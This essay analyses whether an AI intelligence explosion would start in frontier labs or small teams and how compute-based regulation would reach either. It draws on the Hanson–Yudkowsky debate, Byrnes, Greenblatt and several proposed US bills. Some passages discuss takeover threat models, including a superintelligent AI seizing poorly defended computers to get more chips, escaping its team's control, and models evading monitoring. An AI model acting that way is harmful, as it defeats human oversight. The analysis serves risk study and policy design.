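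A leak could close the capability gap overnight, but a rival with fewer chips would then fall behind again. Suppose a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips steals the leader's newest model while the leader is progressing at ten times the ordinary pace. With equal research labour, Greenblatt's formula gives the rival about 35% of the leader's speed, or 3.5 times the ordinary pace. The leader would regain a lead of 30 months of ordinary progress in a little under five months. If the rival also had only a tenth of the labour, because it could run only a tenth as many copies, this would take a little over three months. A rival that could steal or distil a new model every few months would never fall much more than 30 months of ordinary progress behind.

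The lead also shrinks if the acceleration fades. If the leader can't run enough experiments and drops back to its ordinary pace, a group following the same path three months later will soon be only three months of ordinary progress behind again. So a head start would give the leader a lasting advantage only if the fast period continued, or if the leader used the head start to do something the others couldn't undo, such as securing most of the new chip supply.

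## The possibility of an algorithm that needs little compute

The comparisons so far assume that a frontier lab and an outsider use the same methods, with the outsider behind. A small team that discovered a far more efficient way for machines to learn wouldn't have to use those methods. If its own method needed only a few chips, the labs would have much less of an advantage from their clusters, and the decisive step toward an intelligence explosion could happen almost anywhere.

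### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single small project could improve its AI so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, and Hanson doubted it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for very fast self-improvement.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but a few years later it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern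 software would have saved the team, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed conditions that put the best competitor far ahead of the others. The gap tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, which he called "lumpy design", and smaller when competitors can learn about each other's work. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought such factors explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson replied that he couldn't see why AI systems would build on their own gains more than human toolmakers do.

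Neither of them knew how much a project would need to get started. *New report* (2013), Yudkowsky's outline of his later technical report on the subject, still lists the minimal conditions for starting a foom as a great uncertainty.

### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, defends the small-team view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects superintelligence to come from a kind of learning algorithm that nobody has found yet.

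Byrnes's first premise is that language models are the wrong kind of AI. People can found a company and build it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without help from a more capable being, and he believes language models will never do this, however much developers improve them. He doesn't argue for this premise in the post, although much of his conclusion depends on it.

The second premise is that the human brain proves a better algorithm exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this same design learned to farm, do science and build rockets. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single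 H100 GPU can draw 700. People also need far less text than a language model does, and children can invent a grammatical language if they grow up without one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did.

Byrnes concludes from this that the new kind of AI will need very little compute. He also expects that, once it starts to look promising, it will need very little further research to reach superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years he takes AI 2027 to imply.

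His reason is that language models gain useful abilities early by imitating human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the work would go into reaching the level of a skilled person, with little more needed to go beyond it. The system might therefore look unimpressive until shortly before it became superintelligent. Byrnes thinks this last stage would take two years or less, and that a single training run might cover all of it.

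This scenario is not quite a software intelligence explosion, because in Byrnes's account people find the right algorithm and ability then rises sharply even if the AI never improves itself. AI research by the new system would only shorten the final stage. But the scenario would still defeat the argument that an explosion could happen only inside frontier labs, since Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known. Any of them could then use it to start the self-improvement loop.

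### How much computing a brain does

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics chip could run an AI with human ability at human speed, and could also train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100s. Running at full speed, these would finish the training in a little over three weeks and cost about $14,000 at $2.50 per chip per hour.

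Other estimates vary widely. The main method in Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy gave between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second for the brain. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. The table shows what these figures would mean if training an AI took as much computation as a brain performs in about 30 years.

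| Brain's operations per second | H100s needed to run one mind | Operations in 30 years | Cost of training once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 10^22 | $7,000 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 10^24 | $700,000 |
| 10^17 | 100 | 10^26 | $70 million |
| 10^21 | 1 million | 10^30 | $700 billion |

A hobbyist could afford the compute in the first row, and a well-funded startup could afford the compute in any of the first three. At the level in the last row, even the largest frontier labs could run only one mind each and couldn't afford to train it. So the brain is good evidence that a small company could run a human-level mind if it had the right algorithm, but weaker evidence that a hobbyist could.

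Counting arithmetic operations may also be the wrong way to compare brains with chips. One commenter on Byrnes's post argues that the traffic between neurons matters more. He cites an AI-generated estimate, which he had not checked, that matching that traffic would take about 5,000 modern chips.

### Finding the algorithm

These figures apply only if somebody already has the algorithm. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated that evolution's search for it took roughly 10^41 operations, far more than any computer could perform. Researchers can reason and study brains, so they shouldn't have to repeat that search. But we can't infer from the brain's efficiency how many failed experiments they would need.

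If the search requires many full tests, a frontier lab has a huge advantage even when each test needs little compute. Suppose each test takes 2 × 10^22 operations, Byrnes's figure. A team with ten H100s could run about 16 a year, while OpenAI could run about 27,000 on 1% of the chips it had at the end of 2025. A small team would need to choose its experiments much better, or learn most of what it needed from far smaller ones. Byrnes expects the second, because he thinks finding the new algorithm depends on researchers playing with toy models.

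Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could remain undiscovered despite its value. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He adds that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find.

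Another commenter doubts that the brain has one simple secret. Evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain probably combines many separate innovations. If so, researchers who had found only some of them should have a weaker but working system. Byrnes replies that a system with parts missing would do nothing that language models can't already do, so hardly anyone would notice it. A third commenter compares this to copying a steam engine piece by piece, because the copy might not run until the last piece is in place.

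### Whether the first version would need a large cluster

The replies to Byrnes mostly accept that a brain-like algorithm could eventually run on a few chips, but dispute that it would at first. Ryan Greenblatt expects an early version to need perhaps a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. A commenter on Byrnes's post estimates that lifetime total at about 3 × 10^23 operations, so the early version would take about 3 × 10^26, or fifteen times GPT-4's training compute. Greenblatt thinks someone with a big cluster would use such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

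At the same rental price, that training run would cost about $200 million. A startup like Recursive could pay for one such run but not many, so if Greenblatt's estimate is right, frontier labs would have a strong advantage, but not everyone else would be excluded.

Greenblatt also uses Go to argue against Byrnes. He estimates that a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. If the same ratio held for general intelligence, and ten H100s were enough to train a system to match a skilled person, a team would need 300 to 3,000 H100s to train a strongly superhuman system in the same time, which is a number a startup could rent.

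Past breakthroughs in AI mostly support Greenblatt's view. The Transformer gave its largest gains in big training runs, as did many of the other improvements that Forethought and Josephson describe. Byrnes answers that a very different learning algorithm would have its own relationship between compute and performance, so the curves for past methods wouldn't apply. That is possible, but he has no historical example of a general AI method that reached its full power on a few chips.

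Byrnes tries to supply other evidence in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He argues that the core of language models has not kept getting more efficient through thousands of small discoveries. If it had, a new kind of AI would probably need a long period of refinement too. Excluding the Transformer itself and the right training settings, he credits changes to the core learning algorithm with less than a tenfold efficiency gain since 2018.

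Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs about $73 to train, roughly 600 times less than GPT-2 did. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, tuning to particular chips for 2.5, and better learning algorithms for only 5. He fitted these guesses to the total, and he admits he has no experience training language models.

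*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, takes the opposite view and attributes the field's efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes that add up, as Hanson would have expected. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes produced most of the measured gain, which fits Byrnes's view better, although both changes helped most at large scale.

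Where a software intelligence explosion could happen depends heavily on the size of this remaining inefficiency. If the first working version of the algorithm needs ten times a human lifetime's compute, training it would cost about $2 million, and hundreds of organisations could try. If it needs a thousand times a human lifetime's compute, few organisations outside the frontier labs could afford more than one attempt.

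Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. Byrnes's scenario is less strict, allowing up to two years. Greenblatt also gives about a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress arrives before AI can fully automate AI research, but this advance could easily happen inside a frontier lab.

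### Whether the labs would find it or copy it first

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that a new method would reach its full power faster than the last one did. The industry spent most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and it has now built the clusters. A frontier lab willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough compute to train models as large as a human brain.

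Alexander also expects the labs not to pursue new methods while language models keep improving, and to try the proposals they already have if progress stalls. A university group or startup could therefore work for years on an idea the labs considered a distraction, and be the first to get it working.

How long the small team stayed ahead would depend on secrecy and on the length of Byrnes's last stage. The researchers he worries about publish their work and code, so labs can read it too. If the last stage took two years, a lab would have plenty of time to copy the method. If each mind needed one H100, the small team could run ten, while OpenAI could have run 1.7 million on the chips it had at the end of 2025. But if the team kept its work secret and a single training run produced a superintelligence, the labs couldn't copy the method in time.

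A superintelligent system might also get more chips for itself. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that an AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against rivals. Byrnes adds that each stolen chip would make the AI better at getting the next one. So a small team's shortage of chips might not last, though by then the team might no longer control its AI.

The labs could also find the new algorithm themselves, using their automated researchers. Byrnes doubts this because he expects language models to remain ordinary research aids, like a search engine or a programming library. He also says he wouldn't much care if the models did find the algorithm, because he worries about what happens afterwards. That may be reasonable for someone working on safety, but it leaves the labs as the likely place of discovery, since they have the most and the best automated researchers.

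His first answer is less convincing now. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. A search engine could not have produced these proofs. The second came from a startup, Physical Superintelligence, whose research system ran a non-public Anthropic model, so an outsider with access to a lab's model can make discoveries of this kind.

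A mathematical proof is easier to check than a new learning algorithm, whose value may not be obvious for years. In METR's speedrun tests, AI agents mostly adjusted existing methods, and people at Anthropic still did essential parts of the research. Language models have shown that they can find deep ideas, but not yet that they can find a new way to build AI.

Timing also favours the labs. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new kind of AI was 5 to 25 years away. Alexander uses the rule of thumb that a wait will probably last about as long again as it already has. Nine years after the Transformer, this gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. If they are right, the labs' language models would probably start the loop before a small team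 finds a replacement for them. Byrnes's scenario requires language models to stall first, or the new idea to arrive unusually soon.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits. None of the main questions was about where an intelligence explosion would start, but several answers are relevant.

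In 11 of the interviews, researchers discussed compute as a possible limit on automating AI research. Some considered it an engineering problem that more scaling would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half thought companies would keep their strongest research models for themselves, and a fifth thought they would release them. In 10 interviews, researchers gave scarce compute as a reason to keep the models internal, since chips used to serve customers can't also be used for research. One former frontier-lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A startup founder disagreed that labs would keep the models to themselves, because labs that need to raise billions of dollars every year have to show growing revenue.

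Six interviews included the worry that whoever first automated AI research would gain a growing lead over everyone else. In three of these, researchers doubted that labs could keep such a lead, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets, and other people make the same discoveries independently.

The researchers disagreed most clearly about whether automating AI research needs a new idea. Those at frontier companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough, which would favour the companies already making it. Academics more often saw major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove, which makes a discovery elsewhere more plausible. But the academics were also more sceptical that an explosion would happen at all, so few of them predicted Byrnes's scenario.

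Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed are not a random sample. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. The counts also record how often a subject came up, so the 14 researchers who didn't mention compute as a limit may not have thought to. Frontier-lab researchers have seen fast progress firsthand, but people who believe in the current approach also choose to work at those labs, which makes the researchers' confidence in it harder to interpret.

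## What rules aimed at the largest labs would reach

Governments are writing rules for frontier AI before anyone knows where a software intelligence explosion could start. If the feedback loop can run only in a few frontier labs, a government can address the danger by supervising those labs well. If the loop only starts there first, the same rules give governments extra time, but only until someone else can start one too. Strict rules might reduce that time by slowing the leading labs while others catch up.

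The companies a rule covers would also depend on what the government measures, which could be a model's training compute, its capabilities, or the amount of compute its developer uses for research.

### Why a threshold on training compute can miss the loop

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 training operations as their main test of whether a model counts as a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for models above 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds like these as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely. The paper recommends updating the thresholds and adding other measures as the technology changes.

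The filter worked fairly well when the EU drafted its law. Epoch AI notes that pretraining then took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a more capable model. Developers now also improve models through distillation, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. These methods can use a lot of compute that regulators often don't count.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a more direct reason to doubt the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which he attributes to fast algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier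 without a single training run above 10^26, even if it put no limits on its research. Yet he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need so much of it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning.

The two statements are compatible because a training run of 10^26 operations uses only a small share of a frontier lab's compute. At $2.50 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of full speed, the run would cost about $175 million, which is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have completed it in less than two days.

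A lab could run the whole loop below the training-compute threshold, because its automated researchers use inference compute, which doesn't count as training, and most of their experiments are much smaller than a full training run. An outsider could start from an open-weight model and add a little training of its own. It would stay far below the threshold unless the law also counted the original developer's training.

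Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. That would cover more Claude models, but also a growing number of others. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. But a higher threshold would miss even more models like the recent Claudes.

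### What else a rule could measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A lower loss means better predictions. Under his proposal, labs would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

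Kaplan objects that loss doesn't measure any of what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome the limit as part of a larger set of rules.

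Regulators could instead test models' capabilities after training, but they would have to test unreleased models too. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the same index in November, while its best released model scored 179.4. Kaplan wants to combine loss with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research the AI does. Independent evaluators working inside the labs would check the results.

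A rule could also restrict which models a lab uses for research. Gan describes an AI Futures Project proposal to limit labs' AI research to models from nine months earlier. This would target the loop directly, but it may reach too few developers. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed models, so a lab's own researchers could end up using a weaker model than the ones outsiders could download.

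The table compares these measures with a limit on the share of compute that a company spends on research.

| What the rule limits | What a regulator has to check | What the rule could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of one model | Operations used in training | Small experiments, automated researchers and efficient frontier models |
| Pretraining loss | How well the model predicts a shared set of texts | Gains from reinforcement learning |
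| Capability after training | Test results, including those of unreleased models | Developers that nobody thinks to test |
| Age of the model used for research | Which model the researchers use | Research with older models |
| Share of compute spent on research | How the company uses each of its chips | Discoveries that take little compute |

### Moving compute away from research

A limit on total R&D compute covers experiments, automated researchers and training runs. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose such a limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Under it, companies would move chips from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety research.

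Each company would keep a record of every job run on its chips, including who started it and what data and code it used. It would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check the figures.

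In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute used for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%. The 66% consists of 64% for capabilities R&D and 2% for serving customers whose conversations the company later trains on. The share used for serving other customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for R&D that does little for capabilities rises from 4% to 11%.

This is a 3.3-fold cut. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress would fall to 58% of its former speed if the cut applied only to experiment compute. But the cap also covers the automated researchers that do capabilities work. If their labour fell in the same proportion, progress would fall to 30%.

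The cap limits the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, so the amount can keep growing. A company whose compute quadruples every year would have as much for capabilities research after about ten months as it had before the cap, though it would still be well behind where it would have been without one. In the blog post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

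Dean and Larsen treat the choice of companies as a separate question and discuss in an appendix how to limit the cap to frontier companies. One possible test is the total compute a company uses. A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have covered all five frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. It would have left out Recursive, whose contract with Amazon might pay for about 6,000.

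If the threshold were set at that level, a company the rules didn't cover would need a better method or much better researchers to overtake a capped lab. With the chips it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could still have used about 350,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research under a 20% cap. A company just below the threshold would have less than a third of that, even if it used all its chips for research.

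The definition of capabilities research creates a different gap. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, but they treat activities that take very little compute as negligible. That makes sense if experiments are the bottleneck, but less so if Barnett is right that limiting compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

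Even so, the accounting may be useful whichever limit a government chooses. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on what goes into AI research needs this accounting, including a delay on using new models. Otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The same problem arises with chips outside the covered companies, which made up more than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

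### Whom the US bills would cover

Congress has three detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI and a separate bill to ban superintelligence. None has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

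| Proposal | Whom or what it covers | What decides coverage | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The largest developers and most advanced models, in the original version | Developer size and how advanced the model is | Independent checks, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models before release | How advanced the model is | Government approval before release |
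| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Companies developing frontier models | Whether the model counts as frontier | Government testing, safety standards and possible limits on the pace of development |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits | Capability | A ban, and a pause on advanced AI development |

The FRONTIER Act is the most explicit about company size. The original bill varied developers' duties by size, and Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said it focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

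Whether a law covers small startups depends partly on how it measures size. A test based on staff would probably miss startups like Recursive and Mirendil, which use AI agents in place of large research teams. A revenue test would be little better, since a startup can spend years on research before it sells anything. A test based on total compute would be more likely to cover them, if the threshold were low enough.

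The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It would not apply to a model that a lab used only for its own research, even though a software intelligence explosion could begin with such a model.

The draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let CAISI, a government testing body, limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI R&D. The draft could therefore restrict the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, at least in the companies it covers.

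The draft would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, which may be too late if Lifland and colleagues are right about a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027.

The reach of the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts also depends on how regulators define advanced or frontier models. A threshold of 10^26 training operations could leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026. If regulators used capability tests instead, they could include a startup's model, but they would need some way of knowing that the startup had such a model.

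The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the least tied to company size. According to Reason's article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would ban superintelligent systems and their precursors, so in principle it would apply to a ten-person team as much as to OpenAI. The bill's chances looked poor that month, when Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for voting on its AI bills.

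The White House is moving faster, but it is also focusing on frontier developers. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given those developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### Whether rules for frontier labs are enough for now

A rule for a few frontier labs can also affect developers it doesn't cover, because those labs supply much of what their competitors use to keep up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. It should also slow startups that rent the American labs' models for their research.

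Supporters also think the leaders have room to slow down. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a research lead of a few months. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those estimates, American rules could be in place for roughly a year before a foreign lab caught up.

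Rules for frontier labs might come to cover more of the world's compute, since Epoch AI expects the top labs may hold a much larger share of it within a few years.

The opposing view is that the compute needed for a dangerous model will fall until too many groups have enough to build one. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such agreement is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to use them. A reply concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A allows for, so a pause could not last as long.

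Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models. The strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have needed more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 and that newer methods could cut this to about 10^26. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in models that need that much compute or more, monitoring big clusters would work for longer.

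But a startup could already perform 10^26 operations. That would take about 8,000 H100s running for a year at 40% of full speed, not many more than Recursive may be renting. If algorithmic efficiency kept rising about 2.5-fold a year, its average since 2019 by Cunningham and colleagues' simple measure, then two and a half years from now 800 H100s could train an equally good model in a year.

The startup would also need the labs' methods, and some rules could make the theft of those methods more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues warn that if labs stop training better models but continue their research, they will build up algorithms they aren't using. Anyone who stole these could use them on chips the rules didn't cover. A cap on research compute slows the discovery of new algorithms, although a lab could move its chips back to research if the cap ended.

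How much delay frontier-only rules provide therefore depends on who is catching up. The AI Futures Project estimates that a large foreign lab not covered by the rules could catch up in about a year. A startup using the same methods with a hundredth of the chips would probably remain slower than even a capped lab until falling compute requirements or stolen algorithms let it start its own loop. Rules that depend on a project using large amounts of compute would not reach Byrnes's small team with a new algorithm and ten H100s. A ban based on capability would apply to that team, but regulators would have little reason to test its system before it worked.
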